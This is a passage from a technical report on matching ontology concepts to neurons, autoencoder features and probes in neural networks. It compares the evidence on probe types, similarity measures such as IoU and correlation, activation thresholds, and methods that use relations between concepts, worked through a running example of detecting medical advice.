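| Linear probe | yes | 0.940 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its score on labelled texts | yes | 0.917 |
| Word counts, without the model's activity | yes | 0.914 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its published description | no | 0.695 |

Choosing a feature by its description worked badly, even though the concepts came from those same descriptions. Choosing a feature with labelled texts instead closed about 90% of the gap to difference in means, so the main fault was in the descriptions, not the features. Wu and colleagues note that automatically written descriptions are often skewed towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and "gives medical advice" is abstract. The company should therefore use its own labels to search all the features, rather than search the descriptions for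 the word "medical".

The classifier in the fourth row of the table only counts words and doesn't use the model's activity, yet it comes within 0.03 of the best result. Wu and colleagues say that it exploits statistical biases in machine-written text. A score of 0.94 on these texts is therefore weak evidence that the model represents a concept, since a classifier can get most of that score from vocabulary alone.

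AxBench also shows that two directions can detect a concept equally well but differ in how well they steer the model. When Wu and colleagues added each direction to the model's activity to make the model write about the concept, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.24 and the probe direction scored 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 2.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives further reason to blame the descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen matched Gemma Scope features to tags, such as "baseball", that users put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. The matched features steered the model far better than AxBench had reported for features, and about as well as it had reported for a light form of fine-tuning. But they kept only the 50 strongest feature–tag pairs that passed their filters, while AxBench tested a sample of concepts whether or not a good feature existed for them. In ontology-matching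 terms, Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest good alignment precision but don't measure alignment recall, which matters to a company that needs one particular concept.

### When labels are scarce or wrong

Autoencoder features might still help where ordinary probes struggle. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each feature probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative texts, then fitted weights to them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers applied directly to the model's activity.

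The study simulated a practitioner who picks a method by its score on separate validation texts, and measured the test score with and without feature probes among the options. Picking by test score would have favoured whichever side had more methods. With ample, balanced data, the practitioner picked a feature probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including feature probes lowered the average test score slightly.

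They then made the task harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, varying the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and separately flipping up to half the training labels. Feature probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. The test with flipped labels is the most relevant to the company because its labeller makes mistakes, although random flips are less harmful than errors that cluster on near misses.

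In the last test, the authors trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on another, using eight datasets. For example, they changed the language or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Feature probes often did worse than ordinary ones. In one task, which asks whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", the eight selected features included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Dropping the less relevant features improved results on two of the three datasets where the authors tried it. On the third, they concluded that the probe needed all eight.

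Both studies used 2024 autoencoders and comparatively small models, so newer dictionaries may do better. They also measured detection, which isn't quite the goal of matching. If the company only wants an alarm for medical advice, it should probably train a probe. But if it wants to know whether the model already has a unit for the concept, a feature with a slightly lower score can be better evidence than a probe, because nobody fitted the feature's weights to the labels.

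### Small nonlinear classifiers

A concept may be present in the activity without lying along any single direction. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) describe an early experiment with more flexible maps. They started from an ontology they wrote, which defines three types of train, A, B and C, through simpler concepts. For instance, a passenger car is a wagon containing a circle, and a train that is both long and a freight train is of type B. They then trained three image networks, each on 25,000 drawings of trains, to recognise one type each, with about 99% accuracy. The training labels gave only the type of train, not the simpler concepts.

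"Mapping networks" then learned to identify 11 of the ontology's concepts from the image networks' activity. Each mapping network was either a single neuron (a linear probe) or a small network with layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons. It took roughly 10,500 activations as input and was trained on 800 labelled images, with 200 more for validation and 1,000 for testing.

They expected to find the concepts relevant to a network's task. They define relevance logically. A concept is relevant to a type of train if some set of facts doesn't settle whether a train is of that type, but does once the concept is added without contradiction. For example, knowing that a train is long isn't enough to conclude that it is type B, but knowing that it is also a freight train is, so "freight train" is relevant to type B.

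The mapping networks typically extracted relevant concepts most accurately and irrelevant ones least accurately. "Has an open-roof car" was irrelevant to all three networks, and the mapping networks could not extract it from any of them. Two concepts did not fit this pattern. "Has a long wagon" was relevant to type B but hard to extract, apparently because the network could use "long train" and "passenger train" instead. "Long train" was irrelevant to type C but easy to extract, because most type C trains in the images happened to be long.

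A mapping network might need far fewer inputs than it gets. The authors searched backwards from the last layer, repeatedly discarding the 20% of activations that mattered least. On average, about 5% of the activations were enough for similar accuracy, but the number varied enormously:

| Network and concept | Activations kept | Accuracy with all | Accuracy with those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, empty train | 2 of 10,480 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
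| A, war train | 4 of 10,480 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| C, mixed train | 14 of 10,608 | 0.948 | 0.975 |
| A, has a freight wagon | 453 of 10,480 | 0.937 | 0.926 |
| B, has a freight wagon | 2,374 of 10,464 | 0.968 | 0.963 |

A search over single neurons might have come close for "empty train", because the flexible map needed only two numbers, but it would probably have failed for "has a freight wagon" in network B.

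The researchers tested whether the mapping networks responded to the right part of the picture by covering each part of an image in turn with a grey square and recording how the output changed. The output of a mapping network for passenger cars, for example, should change when the square covers the wagon with the circle. They made 1,200 maps of these changes from 100 images, and they judged that the maps made sense in 94% of the images.

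Finally, they combined the extracted concepts with the ontology to justify each network's output. If the mapping networks detected "long train" and "freight train", a reasoning program could derive "type B" and list the steps. They counted a justification as correct if it used only correctly extracted concepts. On 1,000 images for each network, every justification was correct for 85.5% of images with network A, 94.2% with B and 90.6% with C. They add that the justifications are plausible accounts of how the networks might have reached their outputs, but don't necessarily represent how they did. Network B, for example, might carry information about length and freight but recognise type B trains in some other way.

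### How much the probe itself has learned

A mapping network with several layers can compute things that the main network never did. If it recognises freight wagons, the concept might already have been present in the main network's activity, or the mapping network might have built it from simpler shapes. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite have some evidence that the mapping network didn't build its concepts this way. They trained image networks from scratch on the same concepts, and these usually needed more labelled images to reach the same accuracy, so the concepts were easier to learn from the activity than from the pixels. "Has a reinforced car" was also easier to extract from network A, for which it was relevant, than from the other two. If the mapping network had built the concept entirely by itself, it should have been equally accurate on all three.

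Comparing relevant concepts with irrelevant ones requires a model with a narrow task. Almost any concept is of some use to a language model trained on all kinds of text, so there may be no irrelevant concepts to compare.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that does work for language models. Suppose a probe reads each word's part of speech from the model's activity. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed, so that "dog" might always be category 3 and "run" always category 7. The model can't have learned these categories, because the researcher has just invented them. A probe that scores well on the control task must have memorised which word goes with which label. The difference is called selectivity:

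selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In an invented example, a linear probe scores 0.92 on parts of speech and 0.70 on the control, while a larger probe network scores 0.94 and 0.90. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 0.22 for the linear probe but only 0.04 for the larger one, whose high accuracy may come mostly from its capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang found that selectivity can change the conclusion about where a model represents something. In the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at parts of speech than probes on the second, but those on the second were substantially more selective.

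The method relies on words recurring. "Dog" appears in both the training and the test texts, so a probe can memorise its random label in training and reuse it in the test. Whole customer conversations rarely repeat, so a probe trained on random labels for them would score at chance on new ones, however flexible it was. The company could instead give random labels to something that recurs, such as the product or drug a conversation mentions.

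Another check is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that predicted social emotions, because nobody had corrected for the number of areas tested. The paper also cites reports that probes and sparse autoencoders give plausible-looking results even on neural networks with random weights. These results are less surprising than the salmon result, because a random network still preserves a good deal of information about which words went in. The score on the untrained copy shows how much of a match comes from the input alone. The word-counting classifier in AxBench serves a similar purpose.

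### Combining the searches

A researcher also has to choose which layers and tokens to search. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where their baselines did best, and only the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text. Jørgensen and Hansen used the share of a text's tokens on which a feature was active. Medical advice may take up only one sentence in a long reply, so checking the last token could easily miss it, and the share of active tokens would be small. Taking the maximum activation over all tokens seems safer, although a single spurious activation is then enough to mark a text as containing medical advice.

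The four kinds of candidate are most informative when compared. Suppose the company searches every neuron and autoencoder feature, and the best unit is A, with an IoU of 0.55. It then trains a linear probe on separate texts. The probe reaches 0.80 on the probing set, and the same kind of probe reaches 0.35 on an untrained copy of the model. These invented figures would suggest that training has made medical advice much easier to read from the activity, but that no single unit captures all of that information. If the probe had also scored about 0.55, unit A would be nearly as good as any linear direction the company could find, and a poor specification or noisy labels would be more likely explanations for the errors.

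If a nonlinear classifier far outperformed the probe, the result would be harder to interpret, because the classifier might have computed the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. Causal tests have a similar problem, since an unrestricted map can fit almost any hypothesis. Groups of neurons are an intermediate option. They can cover a concept that no single neuron covers, but each added neuron also adds false activations.

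## Choosing a similarity measure

Searching every neuron and autoencoder feature gives the company thousands of four-cell tables. A similarity measure reduces each table to one number, and the unit with the highest number becomes the proposed match. Different measures put different units first, and researchers haven't settled on one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) uses IoU. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein models, uses AUROC. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a study of image models, uses correlation and other scores.

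### Eight measures of overlap

The table below shows eight measures for units A, B and C and for a silent unit, which is never active. N, the number of texts, is 10,000.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (a + d)/N | 0.974 | 0.970 | 0.840 | 0.960 |
| Precision | a/(a + b) | 0.64 | 1 | 0.20 | undefined |
| Recall | a/(a + c) | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| F1 | 2a/(2a + b + c) | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0 |
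| IoU (Jaccard) | a/(a + b + c) | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Corrected Jaccard | √(a(a − 0.8))/(a + b + c) | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Pointwise mutual information | log₂(aN/((a + b)(a + c))) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 2.3 | undefined |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 2 Σ O ln(O/E) | 1,782 | 670 | 1,357 | 0 |

The log-likelihood ratio sums over the four cells. O is the number of texts in a cell, and E is the number expected there if the unit and the concept were unrelated, which is the row total times the column total divided by N. Unit A is active on 500 texts and the concept is present in 400, so they would share 500 × 400/10,000 = 20 texts by chance, but they share 320.

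Accuracy barely separates a useful unit from a silent one, because it counts cell d as agreement. Unit A scores 97.4% and the silent unit scores 96%. Unit C scores only 84%, although it is active on every text with medical advice. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that accuracy settles faster than other measures as the probing set grows, but a stable estimate is of little use when accuracy hardly depends on how well the unit matches the concept.

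Subtracting the agreement expected by chance removes most of the problem. Cohen's kappa does this:

κ = (accuracy − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

For the silent unit, chance agreement is also 96%, so kappa is 0. Kappa is 0.70, 0.39 and 0.29 for units A, B and C, which ranks them in the same order as IoU.

F1 and IoU always rank candidate matches in the same order, because F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). A company can use either, as long as it doesn't compare an F1 from one paper with an IoU from another.

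Pointwise mutual information ranks B first. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the unit's precision to the share of texts with the concept, so for a fixed concept it ranks units exactly as precision does. A unit that fired on only one text would tie with B at 4.6 if that text gave medical advice.

The log-likelihood ratio is far higher for C than for B because it measures how strong the evidence is that the unit and the concept are related at all. Doubling every count in the table would double the ratio and leave IoU unchanged. The evidence that unit C is related to medical advice is very strong, but it doesn't show that C represents medical advice.

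The corrected Jaccard measure lowers the score of matches that rest on very few shared items. If a concept and a unit share one text and neither appears anywhere else, IoU is 1 but the corrected score is √0.2, or about 0.45. The correction makes no visible difference to the scores of units A, B and C. It matters for a concept with only one or two positive texts, because one of 16,000 features could easily be active on just those texts by chance.

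### Evidence from a library

*An Empirical Study of Instance-Based Ontology Matching* (Isaac, van der Meij and colleagues, 2007) compares five measures: Jaccard, corrected Jaccard, pointwise mutual information, the log-likelihood ratio and information gain, which measures how much knowing one term reduces the uncertainty about another. The comparison uses 243,886 books from the National Library of the Netherlands. The library indexes one collection with GTT, a vocabulary of about 35,000 terms, and another with the Brinkman thesaurus, which has about 5,000, but librarians had indexed these books with both. The books serve as the probing set, and every pair of terms has a four-cell table.

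The measures ranked the pairs very differently. The top 10,000 pairs by Jaccard and by log-likelihood ratio overlapped by 39%, and the overlap between mutual information and log-likelihood ratio was only 10%.

The two vocabularies have over 100 million possible pairs, so Isaac and colleagues sampled from each ranking. They took the first 100 pairs, every tenth pair up to the 1,000th and every hundredth up to the 10,000th. Removing pairs with identical names left 1,600. Three native Dutch speakers then judged whether the terms in each pair were equivalent, broader, narrower, related or unconnected.

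The two Jaccard measures had the highest precision and recall at almost every point in the ranking. With the best measure, more than 90% of the first 1,000 matches were correct. Precision was still above 70% when estimated recall reached 70%.

Both figures depend on the assumption that terms with identical names mean the same thing, which Isaac and colleagues themselves call simplistic. They counted all 2,895 such pairs as correct without checking them, and estimated recall as the share of these pairs that a ranking found. The pairs cover more than half of the Brinkman terms. Librarians probably apply two terms with the same name in much the same way, so these pairs may be easier to find than pairs with different names. The OAEI's "recall+" covers pairs with different names, which are more relevant to neurons.

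The ranking of the measures depended on which matches the researchers counted as correct. Corrected Jaccard did better than the log-likelihood ratio when only equivalent terms counted, but the log-likelihood ratio did slightly better when broader, narrower and related terms counted too. Similarly, in the running example, the log-likelihood ratio ranks the broad unit C above B.

They also tried ignoring every term with fewer than ten books. This raised the precision of plain Jaccard but hardly changed that of the log-likelihood ratio, which already accounts for small counts. Recall dropped clearly after about 5,000 matches, because the rule also excludes correct matches between rare terms.

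Finally, they counted every book under a narrower term as also being under the broader term. No measure improved significantly. Corrected Jaccard performed about as well as before, but the precision of the log-likelihood ratio fell sharply when only equivalence counted as a correct match. These results may be partly due to the data, since almost 20,000 GTT terms have no broader term and some of the existing links join a part to a whole, such as "Gospel according to Luke" and "Bible".

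Kirsten, Thor and Rahm, in *Instance-based matching of large life science ontologies*, got a more mixed result from the same idea. They matched branches of the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what genes do, by comparing the proteins that biologists had filed under each concept. One of their measures divides the number of shared proteins by the size of the smaller extension, so a score of 1 means that one concept's proteins include all of the other's. They accepted only pairs that scored 1. When they added proteins from narrower concepts, the share of biological processes and cell components with a match rose from 61% to 86%, but the average number of partners per matched component also rose, from 9 to about 34. They had no reference alignment, so it is unclear how many of the new matches were right. In the running example, this measure gives B and C a score of 1 and A a score of 0.8.

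The library result has had some influence. *Instance-Based Ontology Matching by Instance Enrichment* (Schopman, Wang and colleagues, 2012), a study from the same group, reused corrected Jaccard for French and British library catalogues. It describes Jaccard-like measures as the most common choice for matching by shared instances.

### The activation threshold

All eight measures require an activation threshold, and moving it can change what a unit seems to represent. Suppose the company tries three thresholds on unit A:

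| Threshold | Active texts | Of these, with the concept | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,500 | 380 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Original | 500 | 320 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| High | 150 | 145 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Unit A looks much like the broad unit C at a low threshold and like the narrow unit B at a high one. The company should check whether another threshold would remove the difference before concluding that a unit stands for something broader or narrower than the target.

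Researchers set activation thresholds in different ways. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) counts a feature as active whenever its value is above zero. This is a natural choice for sparse autoencoder features, which are exactly zero on most inputs. For neurons, a common rule is to count the neuron as active on a fixed share of inputs, such as the top 5% or 0.5% by activation.

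Counting a fixed share of texts as active limits a unit's score, because IoU can't exceed the size of the smaller extension divided by that of the larger. If the company counted only the top 0.5% of texts as active, every unit would have an extension of 50 texts, and its IoU with a concept present in 400 texts could be at most 50/400, or 0.125. Even a perfect detector of medical advice would score below unit B. Choosing a separate threshold for each unit avoids this limit but makes it easier for every unit to match the labels by luck, so the company should choose thresholds on one set of texts and compute the scores on another.

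### Measures for graded activity

Three common measures use the activity itself and need no threshold. AUROC, the measure in the AxBench comparison, is the chance that a text with the concept outscores one without it, with ties counting half. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, starts from the texts sorted by activity. Going down the list, recall rises as more of the texts with the concept come in, and each rise is multiplied by the precision at that point:

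AUPRC = Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁)·Pᵢ

Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of texts with the concept, here 0.04. The third measure is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between activity x and label y:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

If the units in the running example could only be on or off, they would get these scores:

| Measure | A | B | C | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
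| AUPRC | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.41 | undefined |

AUROC ranks C first, even though four fifths of the texts that activate C contain no medical advice. These 1,600 false positives are a sixth of the 9,600 texts without medical advice, so C is usually inactive on a random text from that group.

Reducing a unit's activity to on or off loses information. Using the three activity levels from the threshold table instead raises unit A's AUPRC from 0.52 to 0.67, because its strongest activations are nearly all correct.

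A few extreme values can dominate correlation. For example, a hypothetical unit might be active on exactly the 400 texts with medical advice, with an activity of 1 on 390 of them and 100 on the other ten. Its IoU, AUROC and AUPRC would all be 1, but its correlation with the labels would be only 0.22.

### Testing the measures with altered labels

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures, including nearly all those that earlier papers had used to evaluate neuron descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit's activity as the ground truth, so their meanings of "precision" and "recall" are swapped relative to this report's.

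Their example of a unit for pets, active on two dogs and a cat out of six animal pictures, shows the problem they wanted to test for. The unit gets these scores against four possible labels:

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision gives "pet" the same score as "animal", and recall gives it the same score as "dog" and "cat". Only IoU scores "pet" higher than all three.

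Oikarinen and colleagues used two tests to check similarity measures. The missing-labels test starts with the correct concept for a unit and removes half of its positive labels at random, which imitates a concept that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds positive labels at random until there are twice as many, which imitates a concept that is too general. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. They counted a score as lower if it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

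They ran both tests on idealised units that match a concept perfectly and on real units in eight settings, six with image models and two with the language model GPT-2. A measure passed if the score dropped in more than 90% of cases in each of the four results. These are the percentages for real units:

| Measure | Drop when labels are missing | Drop with extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
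| Correlation | 99% | 100% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | pass |
| AUPRC, activity as truth | 96% | 99% | pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | pass |
| AUPRC, labels as truth | 99% | 96% | borderline |
| Precision | 99% | 0% | fail |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | fail |
| AUROC, labels as truth | 53% | 100% | fail |
| Difference in mean activity | 60% | 99% | fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fail |

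Only the first five measures passed. AUPRC appears twice because it depends on which side counts as the truth. A company that sorts texts by activity and checks them against labels computes the borderline version. That version failed only for idealised units whose concept was present in about half of the inputs, which is far from the company's 4%.

Kantamneni and colleagues used the difference in mean activity to shortlist features for their probes. Like AUROC, this measure tends to favour units that are too broad. With on/off activity, it is 0.83 for unit C and 0.78 for unit A.

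Random changes to labels may seem unlike real mistakes about meaning, so the researchers repeated the tests on an image model using broader and narrower classes from WordNet. For example, they used a parent category instead of adding labels at random. The measures that had passed the earlier tests passed these tests too.

### Why rare concepts cause trouble

Most failures occurred with rare concepts. When a concept was present in about half of the inputs, precision was the only measure above that clearly failed the extra-labels test. As the concept became rarer, the drops in accuracy and AUROC shrank towards zero. Suppose the company has a unit that is active on exactly its 400 positive texts, and someone deletes half of the positive labels. The IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, but the AUROC falls only to 0.99, because the 200 new false positives are a tiny share of the texts without the concept.

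This seems to support the common view that AUPRC is better than AUROC for rare classes, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the view is wrong as a general rule. They prove that correcting a wrongly ordered pair of neighbours in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is, but raises AUPRC more if the pair is near the top. In their view, the choice depends on which mistakes matter, not on rarity alone.

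The two results are compatible. AUROC does fall when a unit is too broad, but for a rare concept the fall is so small that noise can hide it. The top of the ranking also matters in concept matching, because a unit that activates most strongly on the wrong texts is a poor counterpart to the concept. McDermott and colleagues warn that AUPRC can favour improvements in groups where the concept is common. If the company gives medical advice mostly to pharmacy customers, selecting by AUPRC might yield a unit that works for them but misses advice to everyone else, so the company should also compute the score for each group separately.

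### Units whose concept is known

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether each measure could find the right answer when the right answer was known. They used units such as the output neurons of image classifiers, which training had tied to particular classes. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and measured how well the scores separated correct from incorrect pairs. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives about 0. These are averages over ten setups:

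| Measure | Separation of correct from incorrect pairs |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC, activity as truth | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Recall | 0.80 |
| AUROC, labels as truth | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 |
| AUPRC, labels as truth | 0.69 |
| Precision | 0.67 |

The researchers think graded measures do better because a threshold discards information and no single threshold suits every neuron. Cosine similarity scored high, but its performance fell almost to zero when they added 1 to every activation in one network, while no other measure's performance changed. This is a serious flaw because such a constant has no meaning for a hidden unit, since the next layer can cancel it. Correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting the averages, so it keeps the benefits without this flaw.

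The evidence for IoU is weaker than the averages suggest. The correct concepts for neurons in hidden layers were unknown, so the study used the concept with the highest IoU for each neuron, which favours IoU in those tests. In one setting with known concepts, the output layer of a place-recognition model, IoU dropped for only 57% of units when labels were missing. The language-model settings also used simple concepts, each a single common token that GPT-2 might predict next, rather than something as complex as "gives medical advice".

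The choice of texts can also make a good measure misleading. Some earlier studies saved effort by combining the inputs that activate a unit most strongly with a few random ones. Correlation failed the extra-labels test when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it on 25 of each. Texts that activate the unit are overrepresented in such a sample, so the score behaves more like precision. Weighting the texts can correct this. If the company labels all 500 texts that activate unit A and a random 950 of the other 9,500, each of the 950 should count ten times.

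### What the studies leave open, and a rule

The library study and the neuron study used very different data, but both support IoU. Both also found that some popular measures give high scores when the connection with the concept is loose. The log-likelihood ratio did this for related library terms, and precision did it for labels that were too general. The two studies can't be compared on correlation or AUPRC, because Isaac and colleagues had no graded activity to test those measures on.

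Neither study gives a minimum score for an acceptable match. Both compared rankings, and the best unit in a ranking may still be a bad match. The best score also rises by chance as the number of candidates grows. Klotz and colleagues found that even untrained autoencoders matched human labels better when they had more features, so they subtract the untrained score from the trained one.

A high score also doesn't mean that the unit responds to the concept itself. Klotz and colleagues edited photographs to remove one object, such as an umbrella, and checked whether the matching feature switched off. Autoencoders with higher scores for single features tended to do slightly worse on this check. On a second dataset, where the edits changed one attribute of a bird, higher scores correlated with better responses.

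Neither study tested the company's exact task. Isaac and colleagues ranked pairs of terms, while Oikarinen and colleagues mostly started with a unit and asked which description fits it. The company starts with a concept and looks for a matching unit, which may not exist. IoU, F1 and correlation treat the concept and the unit alike, so their results should apply to the company's task more readily than those for AUROC or AUPRC.

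For that task, a reasonable rule is to rank units by both correlation and IoU on a random or properly weighted sample, with each threshold set on separate texts. If the two rankings disagree, the company should look at the activations, since a few extreme values may be lowering the correlation or a bad threshold may be lowering the IoU. Concepts with fewer than about ten positive texts need more examples before any score is informative. The company should report all four cells for the chosen unit, along with the threshold. If it wants to use a unit as an alarm rather than as a counterpart for the concept, it should decide how many false alerts it can accept and choose the unit with the highest recall within that limit.

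## Using relations between concepts as evidence

The similarity measures above score each concept separately, but a match for one concept is also evidence about the matches for related concepts. If unit A represents medical advice, a unit for dosage instructions should be active mostly on texts that also activate A. If a proposed dosage unit never fires together with A, at least one of the two matches is doubtful.

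Ontologies define relations between concepts explicitly. In a neural network, the researcher has to measure them, for example by counting how many of the texts that activate one unit also activate another.

### Similarity flooding

Melnik, Garcia-Molina and Rahm (2002), in *Similarity Flooding*, turned this idea into an algorithm that many schema matchers have borrowed from. It gives every possible pair of elements a score and lets neighbouring pairs raise each other's scores. Two pairs are neighbours if the same relation, in the same direction, links their first members and also their second members. Each round applies

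new score = old score + Σ (weight × score of each neighbouring pair)

and then divides all the scores by the largest. If a pair has several neighbours through the same relation, it divides a total weight of 1 among them.

Suppose the company's ontology has three concepts, from most to least general: health information, medical advice and dosage instructions. Suppose also that nearly all texts that activate unit A also activate unit C, and nearly all texts that activate unit B also activate A. The units then form a similar chain, from C to A to B. The company gives each of the nine possible concept-unit pairs a starting value of 1, as if it had no labels.

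The pair "medical advice–A" has two neighbours, "health information–C" above it and "dosage instructions–B" below it, so its score in the first round is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Each neighbour has only one neighbour of its own, so it scores 2. Dividing these scores by 3 gives 1 for "medical advice–A" and 0.67 for each of the other two pairs.

| Pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
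| advice–A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| health–C, dosage–B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| health–A, advice–B, advice–C, dosage–A | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0 |
| health–B, dosage–C | 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0 |

The three pairs that fit together remain because each one raises the scores of the other two. Each pair in the third row has its score raised by only one other pair, so its score grows more slowly and the division gradually reduces it toward zero. In practice, a company would start with IoU or correlation scores instead of 1, and the relations would adjust them.

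The method can match elements whose names don't show that they correspond. In one example, it paired a table called Personnel in one database with a table called Employee in another. Melnik and colleagues also asked volunteers to solve nine small matching problems and counted how many corrections each person would have to make to the algorithm's output. Averaged over seven users, the algorithm saved 52% of the work of matching by hand. It did badly on a problem whose schemas had very simple structure, because it had little to use except names and didn't recognise synonyms. Almost no two users agreed on the intended answer to a given problem, so no algorithm could have scored close to 100%.

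### Attempts on image networks

In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu matched WordNet concepts to neurons and to fitted directions in three networks that classify pictures into 365 kinds of scene. Their dataset marks which pixels show which object, so an extension here is a set of pixels.

One study used WordNet's relations in two ways. The first was to create missing labels. Its dataset marks cats and dogs but not animals, and since every cat and dog is an animal, the marked pixels can be combined into a label for "animal". This raised the number of concepts available for matching from 672 to 1,177. In the network AlexNet, the added concepts made up more than half of the concepts that neurons matched, as measured by intersection over union (IoU). In the Dutch library study, also counting books under broader terms in the hierarchy brought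 no significant improvement, but those terms already had books of their own.

The second use was to group matches into "circuits". Two matches belong to the same circuit if their concepts are close in WordNet and one unit comes earlier in the network than the other. For fitted directions, Massidda and Bacciu checked whether a small push along the earlier direction raised activity along the later one. In a circuit of animal concepts, pushing along the "vertebrate" direction in one layer raised activity along the "placental mammal" direction in a later layer at about 87% of the places that showed a placental mammal. Effects within circuits were consistently positive, but averaged zero when the researchers shuffled the concepts.

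This suggests that relations between concepts are reflected in how a network's parts affect each other. However, every placental mammal is a vertebrate, so the two directions were fitted to heavily overlapping labels. This overlap alone could produce some positive effect. A stricter control would compare these directions with directions for concepts that overlap as much but have no close relation in WordNet.

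Concept induction works in the opposite direction, from a unit to a concept. A program receives examples that activate a neuron and examples that don't, then searches an ontology for a class description that fits the first group and excludes the second. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, did this with a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. They studied the 64 neurons of one late layer in a network that sorts pictures into ten kinds of scene:

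1. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum (the positives) and those that activated it to at most 20% (the negatives). They ignored the rest.
2. They described each image by the objects that annotators had marked in it, and linked each object to the Wikipedia class with the same name.
3. The program returned the class description with the highest coverage, which is the number of positives it fits plus the number of negatives it excludes, divided by the number of images in both groups.
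4. They searched Google Images for the description and accepted it if at least 80% of the new images they tested activated the neuron.
5. On images held back from step 4, they tested whether the neuron responded more strongly to its own label than to the other labels.

Coverage is accuracy in the four-cell table, computed without the middling images. Like accuracy, it can be high for a description that fits nothing when positives are rare, so the check on new images is much more informative than coverage.

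Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with two other ways of naming the neurons. One, CLIP-Dissect, chooses from 20,000 common English words using a model trained on images and text. The other gives lists of the objects in the images to GPT-4, now an old language model.

| Method | Neurons with an accepted label | Of these, significant difference | Distinct labels among those |
|---|---|---|---|
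| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 12 |

GPT-4 named the most neurons, but it often gave several of them the same name. Dalal and colleagues prefer concept induction because it found more distinct concepts and because people can follow the reasoning behind each label. For a company that starts with a list of concepts, the number of distinct labels is more useful than the number of neurons named.

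In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) repeated the procedure with another dataset and another type of network. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of the 32 responded significantly more strongly to their own label than to others. The exceptions were one of the two neurons for "cars", one of the two for "field" and the only one for "plant". A neuron can show a significant difference and still have many false activations. The neuron for "fence" responded to 99% of fence images but also to 78% of the images for other labels.

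Six of the 32 neurons had the label "snowy mountain". Ontology matchers often assume that each concept has at most one counterpart, but this result is a reason not to assume the same of networks.

It is unclear how much the two million classes contributed. Most of the labels that Sen Sarma and colleagues confirmed name ordinary objects, such as "toilet", "sink" and "dishwasher", which annotators could have marked directly. The class hierarchy would matter more for a neuron that responds to a broad class whose members have different names.

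### Matches that rule each other out

Relations can also count against a match. Niepert, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2010), in *A Probabilistic-Logical Framework for Ontology Matching*, give an example from two small ontologies about conferences. Comparing names produces four candidates:

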